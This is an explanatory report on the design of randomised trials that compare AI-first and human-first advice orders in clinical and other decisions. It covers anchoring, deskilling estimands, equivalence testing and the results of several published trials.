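# Randomised trials of AI-first and human-first decision protocols: assignment, washout and the measurement of long-run skill

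## The two protocols and why comparing them needs a trial

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist may get a list of suspected findings along with a scan, or a doctor may get a ranked list of diagnoses. Under an AI-first protocol, the person sees the recommendation before recording any judgement. Under a human-first protocol, the person records a judgement, then sees the recommendation and may revise the judgement.

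Anyone who installs such a system has to pick an order. That choice could affect how many decisions are right while the AI is available and, over months of use, how well the same people decide without it. Researchers have run trials of advice order, but a trial can easily leave out the long-run effect. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly.

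### One case in each order

Suppose the case is a written description of a 62-year-old woman with a cough, a mild fever and two days of breathlessness. She had a knee replaced ten days ago, and one of her calves is swollen. The right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, but the AI suggests pneumonia.

In the AI-first protocol, the clinician sees the case description and the AI's answer together, with the cough and fever listed as supporting evidence. She weighs the description against the recommendation and records one answer. If she considered an embolism before settling on pneumonia, the trial has no record of it.

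In the human-first protocol, she sees the same description but no recommendation. She writes her diagnosis and perhaps how confident she is. The screen then shows "pneumonia" and the AI's reasons. She keeps or changes her answer, and the trial stores both versions. Psychologists call this sequence the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, participants made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and then predicted again. They also had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the advice.

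Real versions of the protocols differ in their details. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists used either a "one-step" or a "two-step" workflow. In the one-step workflow, the X-ray and the AI's findings appeared together. In the two-step workflow, the radiologist marked findings first and then clicked a button to reveal the AI's. The one-step workflow counts as AI-first here, even though a radiologist might look at the image before the AI's list, because the definition depends on what the person has recorded.

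In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave doctors a chatbot. Doctors in the AI-first arm pasted the case into it at the start. Those in the human-first arm worked out their answers with ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot together, read its output, and then revised or kept their answers. Because the chatbot received the doctor's answers only in the human-first arm, the two arms may not have received the same advice. The comparison would be cleaner if the chatbot generated its recommendation from the case alone in both arms.

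### Two opposite worries

The worry about the AI-first protocol is that the recommendation will anchor the clinician's judgement. Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one meets, accurate or not, and to adjust too little afterwards. With "pneumonia" already on the screen, the clinician may take the fever as confirmation and attribute the swollen calf to the knee operation. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the AI much. When she has to estimate a number, such as the probability of cancer, her answer may fall between the AI's figure and the one she would have given alone.

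Automation bias is a related idea. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the formal definition: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to a commission error, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the clinician accepts pneumonia. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the person misses something because the system did not flag it, as the clinician might miss the calf if the AI's output leaves it out. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's text of *Article 14* describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

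Some researchers treat automation bias and anchoring as near-synonyms. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, regard anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias. The distinction is still useful for a trial of advice order, because automation bias always concerns a machine, while a person can anchor on anything, including their own answer.

That possibility is behind the worry about the human-first protocol. In the reverse case, the AI correctly recommends embolism but the clinician has already written pneumonia, so the advice helps only if she changes her mind. Psychologists call it advice discounting when people give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, give several explanations, which can all hold at once. People may anchor on their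 first estimate. They know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own view looks better supported, and they may also be overconfident. Fogliato and colleagues add that people dislike reversing a conclusion they have put effort into, look for evidence that fits it, and find it tiring to reopen a finished analysis.

Changing the order would probably not remove all of this resistance. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* points out that people discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the task and so have no first answer to defend.

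The case for committing to an answer first rests on cognitive forcing, which means making people think at the moment of decision, in this setting usually before they see advice. Doctors used the idea before AI researchers did. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes it as a technique that doctors learn, in which they deliberately switch to analytic reasoning in situations where intuition tends to fail. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built the idea into three software designs. One asked for a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared, which is the human-first protocol. Another held the suggestion back for 30 seconds, and the third showed it only to people who clicked for it. The human-first protocol is therefore just one form of cognitive forcing, and it doesn't guarantee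 careful thought, because a clinician in a hurry can type the first thing that comes to mind.

Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, raise a further worry about AI-first for medical students. They fear that students who consult AI before forming hypotheses will learn to check diagnoses but not to produce them. They recommend a "reasoning-first" pathway, but state that the effects they attribute to each pathway are conceptual and not established. Both worries remain conceptual until someone measures the effects.

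### Accuracy, reliance and unassisted skill

Accuracy with the AI is the share of final decisions that are correct when the AI is available. Reliance is how far the AI's recommendation moves the decision. Unassisted skill is how well a participant decides new cases without the AI. People often confuse these three measures, but a protocol can look good on one and poor on another.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an AI and a clinician working alone agree on 70. Of the other 30, the AI is right on 20 and the clinician on 10. A clinician who always follows the AI gains 20 right answers and loses 10, a net gain of 10. One who follows it in a random half of the disagreements gains 10 and loses 5 on average, a net gain of 5. A protocol that anchors people on the AI could therefore raise accuracy because the AI is right more often, without anyone thinking more carefully. If the AI were right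 on 10 of the disagreements and the clinician on 20, always following the AI would leave the clinician with 10 fewer right answers.

For numerical judgements, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician first puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees 30% from the AI and settles on 15%, the weight given to the advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. A bigger problem for comparing the two orders is that the AI-first protocol does not collect the first estimate the formula needs. An AI-first arm alone also cannot show how often people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is how Rosbach and colleagues measure automation bias. They solved this by collecting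 independent judgements in a separate session two weeks earlier. A simpler option is to plant cases on which the AI is wrong and compare how often each arm ends up with the AI's answer.

Unassisted skill is even harder to assess. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a person produces with an AI from what the person carries into the next task. They warn that a fall in performance when the AI is removed is not by itself evidence of damage. A clinician who scores 70% before using an AI, 85% with it and 70% after losing it is as skilled as before.

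Deskilling means lower unassisted skill after AI use than the same person would have had without it. A clinician whose unassisted score rises from 70% to 71% over a year of AI use has therefore been deskilled if a year of ordinary practice would have taken her to 75%. Nobody can observe the 75%, because she spent the year using AI. It has to be estimated from other people, and the estimate is only as good as their resemblance to her. The colonoscopy study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite on deskilling was observational, so it has this problem.

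### Why participants should not choose their own protocol

Comparing clinicians who already work in each order can show a difference in skill that the protocols did not cause. Suppose 100 experienced clinicians average 80% without AI, 100 novices average 60%, and neither protocol affects skill. If three-quarters of the experienced clinicians choose human-first and three-quarters of the novices choose AI-first, the human-first users will average 75% and the AI-first users 65%, a ten-point gap due only to who chose each protocol.

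Experience is a confound here, meaning a difference between the arms, other than the protocol, that could produce the result. Drug researchers have the same problem when doctors choose treatments according to how well they expect a patient to do. *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus statement on bowel disease, calls this confounding virtually unavoidable without randomisation.

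Statistical adjustment can account for experience, because years in practice are easy to count, but it does much less about traits that nobody recorded. One such trait may be Need for Cognition, psychologists' term for a person's motivation to engage in effortful thinking. A clinician with a lot of it might well choose the human-first protocol, and might also keep improving all year under either one.

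*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, includes both a randomised and a non-randomised comparison. Participants solved puzzles alone, then went through a phase in which some of them could request AI help, then worked alone again. The researchers randomised how much a request cost, so a difference between those groups is evidence about the effect of the cost. They also compared people who had asked for help with people who had not, but that comparison is much weaker because anyone struggling with the puzzles had more reason to ask.

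Random assignment leaves the choice of protocol to chance. Each participant has a known probability of landing in each arm, and nobody involved can predict or influence the result. In the example above, about half of each experience group would go to each protocol, so both arms would average about 70% and the false gap would disappear. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody thought to measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, adds that random assignment lets analysts calculate how likely it is that a difference reflects chance. Some imbalance may remain, but as *Use of randomisation in clinical trials* notes, it will be due to chance and not systematic bias.

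Random assignment can only balance differences between participants. If the human-first protocol takes longer per case, the extra time is part of the protocol and remains a confound however carefully the trial assigns participants.

Some participants will also stray from the protocol they were given. Intention to treat means analysing all participants in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 70 doctors broke the instructions on at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. All six were in the human-first arm, and the researchers kept them there. Dropping them would have meant comparing only the human-first doctors who followed the instructions with everyone in the AI-first arm. However, intention to treat estimates the effect of being assigned a protocol, which may be smaller than the effect of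 following it.

### A trial to reason with

A hypothetical trial, with illustrative numbers, will help explain the remaining design choices. It enrols 240 clinicians, some in training and some senior, from several hospitals, and randomly assigns 80 to each of three arms. Every week for a year, they all diagnose the same ten written cases. One AI system makes a recommendation for each case from the text alone, so clinicians in both AI arms see the same advice. The advice is wrong in about two cases in ten.

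| Stage | AI-first arm | Human-first arm | No-AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first week | Unassisted test | Unassisted test | Unassisted test |
| Each weekly case | See the case with the recommendation, then record an answer | Record an answer, see the recommendation, then keep or revise the answer | Record an answer |
| Every three months | Unassisted test on new cases | Unassisted test on new cases | Unassisted test on new cases |

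Clinicians in all three arms may use ordinary reference works and get the same feedback on their answers. They will know which protocol they are following, but the doctors who grade the answers will not.

Everett and colleagues' trial, which used up to six written cases in a one-hour session, is the nearest model for the weekly cases. It had no separate no-AI arm, and its figures for unaided doctors came from the first answers in the human-first arm. That works for a single hour, but after six months those first answers would come from clinicians who had been using AI all that time, so the hypothetical trial needs a separate group who have not used it.

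Two terms from the design of drug trials also apply to the repeated tests in such a trial. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* describes carryover as an effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later one. For example, a clinician might still reason in the AI's categories after the AI is removed. A washout is an interval between conditions or tests, meant to let carryover or memory of the cases fade.

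## Which effects the trial should estimate

The question "Does the AI-first protocol harm skill?" is too vague for a trial. It could mean that clinicians end up worse than they would have been without AI, worse than under the human-first protocol, or worse than they were a year earlier. These questions can have different answers in the same trial, so researchers have to choose their estimand first, which means specifying the outcome, the two conditions being compared, the people and the time. Drug researchers already work this way. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from an international body that sets standards for drug trials, defines a treatment effect as a comparison with what would have happened to the same people under the alternative.

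### Four scores for the same clinicians

Statisticians express this idea with potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each condition, whether or not that condition occurs. At the end of the year-long trial, a clinician has four potential scores, depending on whether she has been using AI for the past year and whether she has it for today's cases. Researchers can see only one of these scores on any case and have to estimate the others from clinicians with different randomly assigned histories.

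Suppose these are the average scores the 240 clinicians would get under each combination:

| | AI available today | No AI today |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the past year | 82% | 71% |
| No AI for the past year | 85% | 75% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects as differences between such scores. The formulas below simplify their notation. Y(past, today) is the average score, where 1 means AI and 0 means no AI.

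| Effect | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | Having AI all along, compared with never having it | 82 − 75 = +7 |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Getting AI for the first time today, compared with never having it | 85 − 75 = +10 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Using AI today after a year of use, compared with using it today for the first time | 82 − 85 = −3 |
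| Skilling (λ) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Losing AI today after a year of use, compared with never having it | 71 − 75 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because Y(0,1) cancels out:

[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

In the example, +10 and −3 add up to +7. This sum does not include the skilling effect. A hospital that tracked only decisions made with the AI would see the seven-point gain but not the four-point loss in unassisted skill. This report calls a negative skilling effect deskilling, while a positive one means that AI use has left people better at deciding alone.

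The split between immediate and habituation effects comes from Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*. They had in mind interventions that wear off, such as the home energy reports that Allcott and Rogers studied in the United States. Households cut their energy use after the first monthly report, but the effect shrank dramatically after a few more. Wang and Baiocchi added the global and skilling effects for human decisions with algorithmic advice. (Anyone reading both papers should note that λ stands for habituation in the older one and skilling in the newer one.)

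These definitions assume that one clinician's AI use does not affect another's decisions. This could fail if colleagues in different arms talk about their cases. They also assume that clinicians do not change their behaviour because of what they expect to happen later, as someone might by practising harder in the weeks before losing the AI. Wang and Baiocchi further assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout and recommends a single decision. They note that large language models fall outside that scope, although the same ideas apply to them.

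The hypothetical trial would supply only three of the four scores. Its weekly cases give Y(1,1), and its quarterly unassisted tests give Y(1,0) and Y(0,0). No participant first uses AI at month twelve, so the trial cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation at that point. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four scores with a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people start using the AI at staggered times and others stop.

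### When the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs

In the example, the AI helps straight away and then helps less. Wang and Baiocchi offer two explanations: clinicians may have come to accept whatever the AI recommends, or they may have grown tired of it and started ignoring good advice. Retraining could help in either case, but it would need to make clinicians rely on the AI less in the first and more in the second. The signs alone don't distinguish these explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews. Planted cases with wrong advice should also help, because clinicians who accept everything will do badly on those, while clinicians who ignore the AI will do badly on cases where it is right.

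If habituation were −12 instead of −3, the global effect would be −2, and an AI that looked excellent in its first week would be doing harm by the end of the year. If instead the immediate effect were −5 and habituation were +9, the AI would confuse people at first but end up helping by 4 points. Wang and Baiocchi call the early stage a "burn-in" period and recommend letting people get through it on realistic practice cases, or making the interface easier to learn.

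An hour-long experiment comparing advice orders can capture little beyond the immediate effect of each protocol. Typing a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may feel awkward for the first ten cases and routine by the five-hundredth. It may also become a formality, and the benefit of committing to an answer would then fade.

A change in the global effect over time isn't necessarily habituation, however. Suppose the AI was worth 12 points in the first week and 7 at month twelve. Nobody has had time to habituate in the first week, so the global and immediate effects are both +12. The five-point fall then splits as follows:

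change in global effect = change in immediate effect + habituation = (10 − 12) + (−3) = −5

The two-point part is unrelated to repeated AI use. Clinicians may have improved with experience and needed less advice, or the cases may have changed.

### How often trials look for such changes

Wang and Baiocchi's count of 51 trials out of 274, or 18.6%, comes from a rapid review in their appendix. They used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to search for papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 and to screen about 5,000 of them. They kept 246 papers, which reported 274 trials. Of these, 206 took place in laboratories or used written scenarios, and 68 took place in real working conditions. Medicine accounted for 149 of the 274.

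In each of these trials, at least one person used the algorithm repeatedly, so the effect could have changed with exposure. The median trial had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each, less than three weeks' work in the hypothetical trial.

The figure of 51 includes any trial whose researchers looked at changes with repeated exposure or at effects that lingered after the algorithm was gone, so the number that measured unassisted skill after AI use may be much smaller. The classification was also difficult. One person checked the entries that Elicit had extracted and reversed 36 of them on this point, 22 from "no" to "yes" and 14 the other way. The review covered only trials that compared assisted with unassisted decisions, so it would have excluded a trial of AI-first against human-first with no unassisted condition. These limits do not change the broad picture that most trials do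 not address the problem.

### Later skill and the current advantage of the tool

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two quantities for studies in which people use AI to judge whether claims are true. Both also work for diagnosis. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference in later unassisted performance between people who practised in one way and people who practised in another:

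Epistemic Transfer Effect = average later score after practice A − average later score after practice B

The later test has to use new claims, since old ones would partly test memory, and come after a delay, for instance one to two weeks, so that short-lived effects can fade. Participants must not have access to the AI or anything equivalent during the test. Researchers also have to specify what else participants may use, because judging a claim with a search engine and judging it from memory are different abilities.

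When practice B means deciding without AI, this is close to Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect with a delay added. Trattner also includes the schedule of tests in the definition, because taking a test is a form of practice. People may have more skill after a year of AI use with four unassisted tests than after a year of AI use with no such tests.

Tool-Removal Cost is the difference that having the tool makes now, among people with the same history:

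Tool-Removal Cost = average score with the tool − average score without it

In the running example, the Tool-Removal Cost is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), or 82 − 71 = 11 points. A drop in score when the AI is removed does not measure damage, because the Tool-Removal Cost would still have been 85 − 75 = 10 points if the year had changed nothing about the clinicians. It can also rise when skill improves. Clinicians who scored 90% with the AI and 78% without it would have a Tool-Removal Cost of 12 points, although they would score 3 points higher alone than clinicians who had never used AI. Trattner kept the word "cost" for continuity but warns that the quantity does not measure lost skill or dependence.

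Estimating Tool-Removal Cost requires randomising which cases come with the AI, even if it is used only to measure the tool's current value. Trattner describes a study in which participants judged four claims with the AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points in one AI arm and 27.7 in the other. Because the unassisted claims always came last, tiredness or the order itself could explain some of the fall, so Trattner does not treat the gaps as estimates of Tool-Removal Cost.

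An experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two quantities. Participants in the AI arm had help with 12 problems and then faced three without it. Their performance dropped when the help was removed, but a more informative result is that they solved fewer of the last three problems, and skipped more, than participants who had never had AI. That comparison has the form of a skilling effect, though measured within minutes. In the first experiment, more people seem to have dropped out of the control group, which may have exaggerated the gap, and the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

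Trattner gives a hypothetical example of how much the answer depends on the comparison. Three groups practise in different ways, and all later judge new claims without AI:

| Type of practice | Later accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Checking claims with AI | 70% |
| Checking claims without AI | 70% |
| No additional practice | 60% |

The Tool-Removal Cost in the AI group is 20 points. Compared with practice without AI, the Epistemic Transfer Effect is 70 − 70 = 0. Trattner calls this profile "verification on loan", meaning that people do better while they have the tool but afterwards do no better than people who practised without it. Compared with no additional practice, the effect is 70 − 60 = +10, so the AI practice also taught people something. Both descriptions are correct, and neither can be worked out from the Tool-Removal Cost alone.

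*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real participants. It tested a fact-checking system, then asked people to judge new claims without it ten days later. Accuracy was 58.7% and 60.8% in the two AI arms, 61.4% among people who had only read unrelated news, and 77.1% among people who had checked claims themselves. AI-assisted checking seems to have made little difference compared with reading unrelated news, but it looks about 16 to 18 points worse than checking claims oneself.

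The larger gap is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers added the self-checking group in a later phase, so they did not randomise it alongside the others. Only 45.8% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and people who enjoy checking claims may have been more likely to return.

### Three comparisons for two protocols

Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect compares AI use with no AI use. A trial of advice order has two kinds of AI use, so it needs a skilling effect for each, plus the difference between them:

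- AI-first against no AI: Y(AI-first, 0) − Y(0,0)
- human-first against no AI: Y(human-first, 0) − Y(0,0)
- AI-first against human-first: Y(AI-first, 0) − Y(human-first, 0)

The last is the AI-first skilling effect minus the human-first one, and neither effect can be recovered from the difference alone. The table gives three possible sets of unassisted scores at month twelve.

| What happened | AI-first | Human-first | No AI | AI-first against no AI | Human-first against no AI | AI-first against human-first |
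|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both protocols harm skill equally | 71% | 71% | 75% | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Both harm skill, AI-first more | 69% | 73% | 75% | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Human-first builds skill, AI-first has no effect | 75% | 79% | 75% | 0 | +4 | −4 |

In the top row, clinicians lost 4 points under both protocols, so the two look equally safe when compared only with each other. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the general point that a difference near zero is compatible with both groups having changed by the same amount. In each of the other two rows, the gap between the protocols is −4. In one of them, a hospital that switched to human-first would reduce the harm, while in the other it would gain a benefit that ordinary practice does not provide.

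Comparing only the two orders is still useful. If a hospital has already installed the AI and will not remove it, it can only choose the order, and a four-point difference is a good reason to prefer human-first, whatever its cause. But researchers who want to draw any conclusions about deskilling also need a comparison group of clinicians who don't use AI, and choosing that group includes deciding what those clinicians should do instead.

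### Relative and absolute loss

All three comparisons measure clinicians against other clinicians at the same moment. They do not show whether anyone has improved or declined since the start. Deskilling here means a loss relative to other clinicians, so a clinician can count as deskilled even while her own score rises. A patient who sees her when the AI is down might care more that she is no worse than last year.

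An absolute loss can also occur without a relative one. If clinicians in all three arms fell from 70% to 66%, the AI could not be the cause. The trial's written cases might instead have crowded out more useful training.

Absolute change is harder to measure, because it requires tests of equal difficulty. If the cases at month twelve are 5 points harder than those at the start, clinicians whose skill has not changed will appear to have lost 5 points. Trattner warns against interpreting a before-and-after difference as learning or loss when the sets of items are uncalibrated. Comparisons between arms avoid this problem as long as all arms take the same tests.

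If the gap between the AI-first and no-AI arms shrinks from 4 points to 2 between two tests, the AI-first clinicians may have recovered, or the no-AI clinicians may have got worse. Researchers should therefore report each arm's scores as well as the differences between arms.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

Someone who favours the human-first protocol will want to show that it does no harm, which requires evidence that a difference is absent. An ordinary significance test can't provide this. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The data might be equally unsurprising if there were a sizeable effect, especially in a small trial.

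Researchers can instead test whether the difference is too small to matter. They first choose equivalence margins, the largest differences in each direction that they would ignore. Then they run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the lower margin and one of the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper margin. If they reject both, they can conclude that the difference lies between the margins. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins.

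Suppose the human-first arm scores 74% at month twelve and the no-AI arm 75%, with 80 clinicians in each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference is 12 × √(1/80 + 1/80), or about 1.9. The ordinary test comes nowhere near significance. Let the margins be 3 points either way:

lower test: (−1 + 3) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.05

upper test: (−1 − 3) ÷ 1.9 ≈ −2.1

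Rejecting both hypotheses would require a lower result of at least 1.65 and an upper result of at most −1.65. The data rule out a gain of 3 points but not a loss of 3, so the trial is inconclusive. The 90% interval runs from about −4.1 to +2.1, which means the human-first protocol could still be lowering clinicians' scores by 4 points.

A larger trial might establish equivalence within 3 points. By Lakens's formula, it would need about 275 clinicians per arm to have an 80% chance of doing so, assuming that the true difference is zero and that the analysis does not use baseline scores. A single arm of that size would be larger than all three arms of the hypothetical trial combined.

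The margins need as much thought as the sample size. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend that researchers prominently state and justify the smallest difference that would change practice. For psychologists who have no such standard, Lakens suggests falling back on the smallest effect their sample gives them enough power to detect. That would be a poor choice here because, with 80 clinicians per arm, it gives margins of about 5.6 points, so researchers could declare a protocol equivalent to no AI even if it had caused the four-point loss in the example. Researchers should base the margin for deskilling on how many extra missed diagnoses would be acceptable, and fix it before they see the results.

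Precise data can also show a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter. A very large trial might detect a loss of half a point, which is well within margins of 3 points.

Trattner's study randomised 552 US adults to see the AI's answer first, to see evidence and commit to a judgement before the answer, or to practise with sources alone. About a week later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. The comparison between the two AI orders gave p = 0.052, and an equivalence test with margins of 5 percentage points was inconclusive, so the study established neither a difference nor equivalence.

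The news comparison in *Althea* needs the same caution. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower in one of the AI arms than among people who had read unrelated news, and Churina and colleagues describe the groups as statistically indistinguishable. The test result they report implies a 90% interval from roughly 9 points worse to 4 points better, so a moderate loss remains possible.

Non-adherence also weakens claims of equivalence, as ICH points out for drug trials. When people stop or switch treatments, the arms can look alike even if the treatments have different effects. If half the human-first clinicians look up the AI's answer before typing their own, the two AI arms will converge, and an intention-to-treat analysis may find them equivalent because so many people followed the same protocol. Researchers who hope to show equivalence therefore need to record what clinicians did on each case and decide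 beforehand how the estimand will handle departures from the assigned protocol.

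## What trials of advice order have found

Trials of advice order have had conflicting results. Of two experiments with doctors, one found a slight advantage for AI-first and the other found an advantage for human-first. Differences in the quality of the AI's advice may explain part of the conflict, because order seems to matter most when the advice is wrong.

### An hour with a chatbot

The trial by Everett and colleagues enrolled 39 doctors in training and 31 senior ones, almost all in internal medicine. They joined remotely in groups of up to five and completed as many of the six written cases as they could in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which arm it came from. The researchers randomised whole sessions, not individual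 doctors. The AI-first arm had 27 doctors, who finished 108 cases, and the human-first arm had 43, who finished 146.

The average score was 85% in the AI-first arm and 82% in the human-first arm. After allowing for differences between cases and between doctors, the gap was 3.0 points in favour of AI-first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers planned enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points, so this result does not show that the two orders are equivalent. However, a large advantage for human-first is unlikely in this setting, since the interval extends only 1.7 points in that direction.

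The gap was wider on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a mark out of four. The two arms were almost level on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point gap is the trial's best evidence for AI-first, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory. They also used a t-test on individual cases, which treats four cases from one doctor as if they came from four different doctors and so probably overstates the result's precision.

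AI-first doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case and human-first doctors took 688, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding the six human-first doctors who broke the instructions raises that group's average to 723 seconds and makes the difference statistically significant. Following the human-first protocol may therefore take about a minute and a half longer per case, and the extra time could itself affect accuracy.

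Neither arm did better than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues report the AI's average score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract, but the higher figure appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded. Both figures are based on 30 of the AI's answers from the AI-first arm. Unaided doctors averaged 75%, so the AI-first arm may have scored slightly higher than the other arm just by moving doctors closer to the AI's answers.

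### Where the 75% comes from

The trial had no separate no-AI arm, so the 75% is the average score of the first answers in the human-first arm. The human-first gain of 6.8 points is therefore a before-and-after difference in the same doctors, and it includes anything they would have gained from a second look at the case without AI. They also knew that the chatbot was coming, and may have put less effort into a first answer they could change. The AI-first gain of 9.9 points compares the single, final answers of one group of doctors with the provisional answers of another. A separate arm whose members answered, reviewed the case and answered again, all without AI, would give a fairer baseline.

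The first answers are still useful for seeing where advice helped or harmed. After seeing the AI's output, the human-first doctors scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. The AI-first arm can't be analysed this way because its doctors gave no answers before seeing the AI's output.

The advice itself was also a problem. The researchers had told the chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. They checked 29 cases from each arm and found that when the chatbot had received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. Without those answers, its list included all three diagnoses that a human-first doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the chatbot had the doctor's answers and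 24% when it didn't.

The chatbot's analysis was anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. If a doctor in the human-first arm gave three poor diagnoses, the supposedly independent AI analysis was more likely to include them, which would look like confirmation. The trial therefore compared independent advice given first with advice given second that partly repeated the doctor's own answers. Human-first might have done better if the chatbot had never seen those answers.

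In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing, the human-first order worked best. Diagnoses were most accurate when the advice came after an initial diagnosis, less accurate when it appeared alongside the clinical information, and least accurate with no AI. The physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, a difference that an average score over all cases can hide.

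### Correct advice and misleading advice

A trial that tests whether people can tell good advice from bad has to control when the advice is wrong. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, did this with 240 student teachers at one Chinese university, assigning 80 to each of three arms: human-first, AI-first and no AI.

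Each of the 12 main cases described a classroom situation and offered four teaching plans and four rationales. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the rationale matched the choices of a seven-expert panel, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. In one case, a student rarely spoke in class discussions but took notes and finished the work. The experts' answer was that silence alone is weak evidence of disengagement. The misleading advice was that the student was disengaged and that the teacher should call on students at random.

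Yan drafted the advice with GPT-4 and edited it, so that everyone with the same version of a case saw the same text. Each participant in the AI arms got correct advice on six cases and misleading advice on the other six. Half of each arm had the two sets swapped, so the misleading advice did not simply fall on the harder cases. AI-first participants answered after seeing the advice and were then asked to reread the case and revise if they wished. Participants in the no-AI arm had the same chance to revise. Human-first participants revised only after seeing the AI's recommendation.

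After Yan excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed, 72 human-first and 76 AI-first participants remained:

| Advice | Human-first accuracy | AI-first accuracy | Human-first minus AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% | −1.0 |
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% | +16.2 |

When the advice was misleading, human-first participants clearly did better, and this held when Yan added the excluded participants back into the analysis. AI-first participants copied both parts of the misleading recommendation 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for human-first participants. The gain in correct answers was smaller than this 21-point difference because human-first participants made other mistakes about 5 points more often.

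AI-first participants given misleading advice did worse than those in the no-AI arm, while human-first participants given misleading advice did about as well as those without AI. With correct advice, both AI arms did better than the no-AI arm. Human-first participants still used the advice. Correct advice changed a wrong first answer into a right one in 19.5% of cases, and misleading advice changed a right first answer into a wrong one in 10.3%.

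Yan's design does not show why answering first helped. Human-first participants produced their own answer, committed to it and then saw the advice when revising it, and any of these could have mattered. Other weaknesses are that Yan did not preregister the analysis, carried out the random assignment personally in Excel without concealing it, and gave everyone the cases in the same order.

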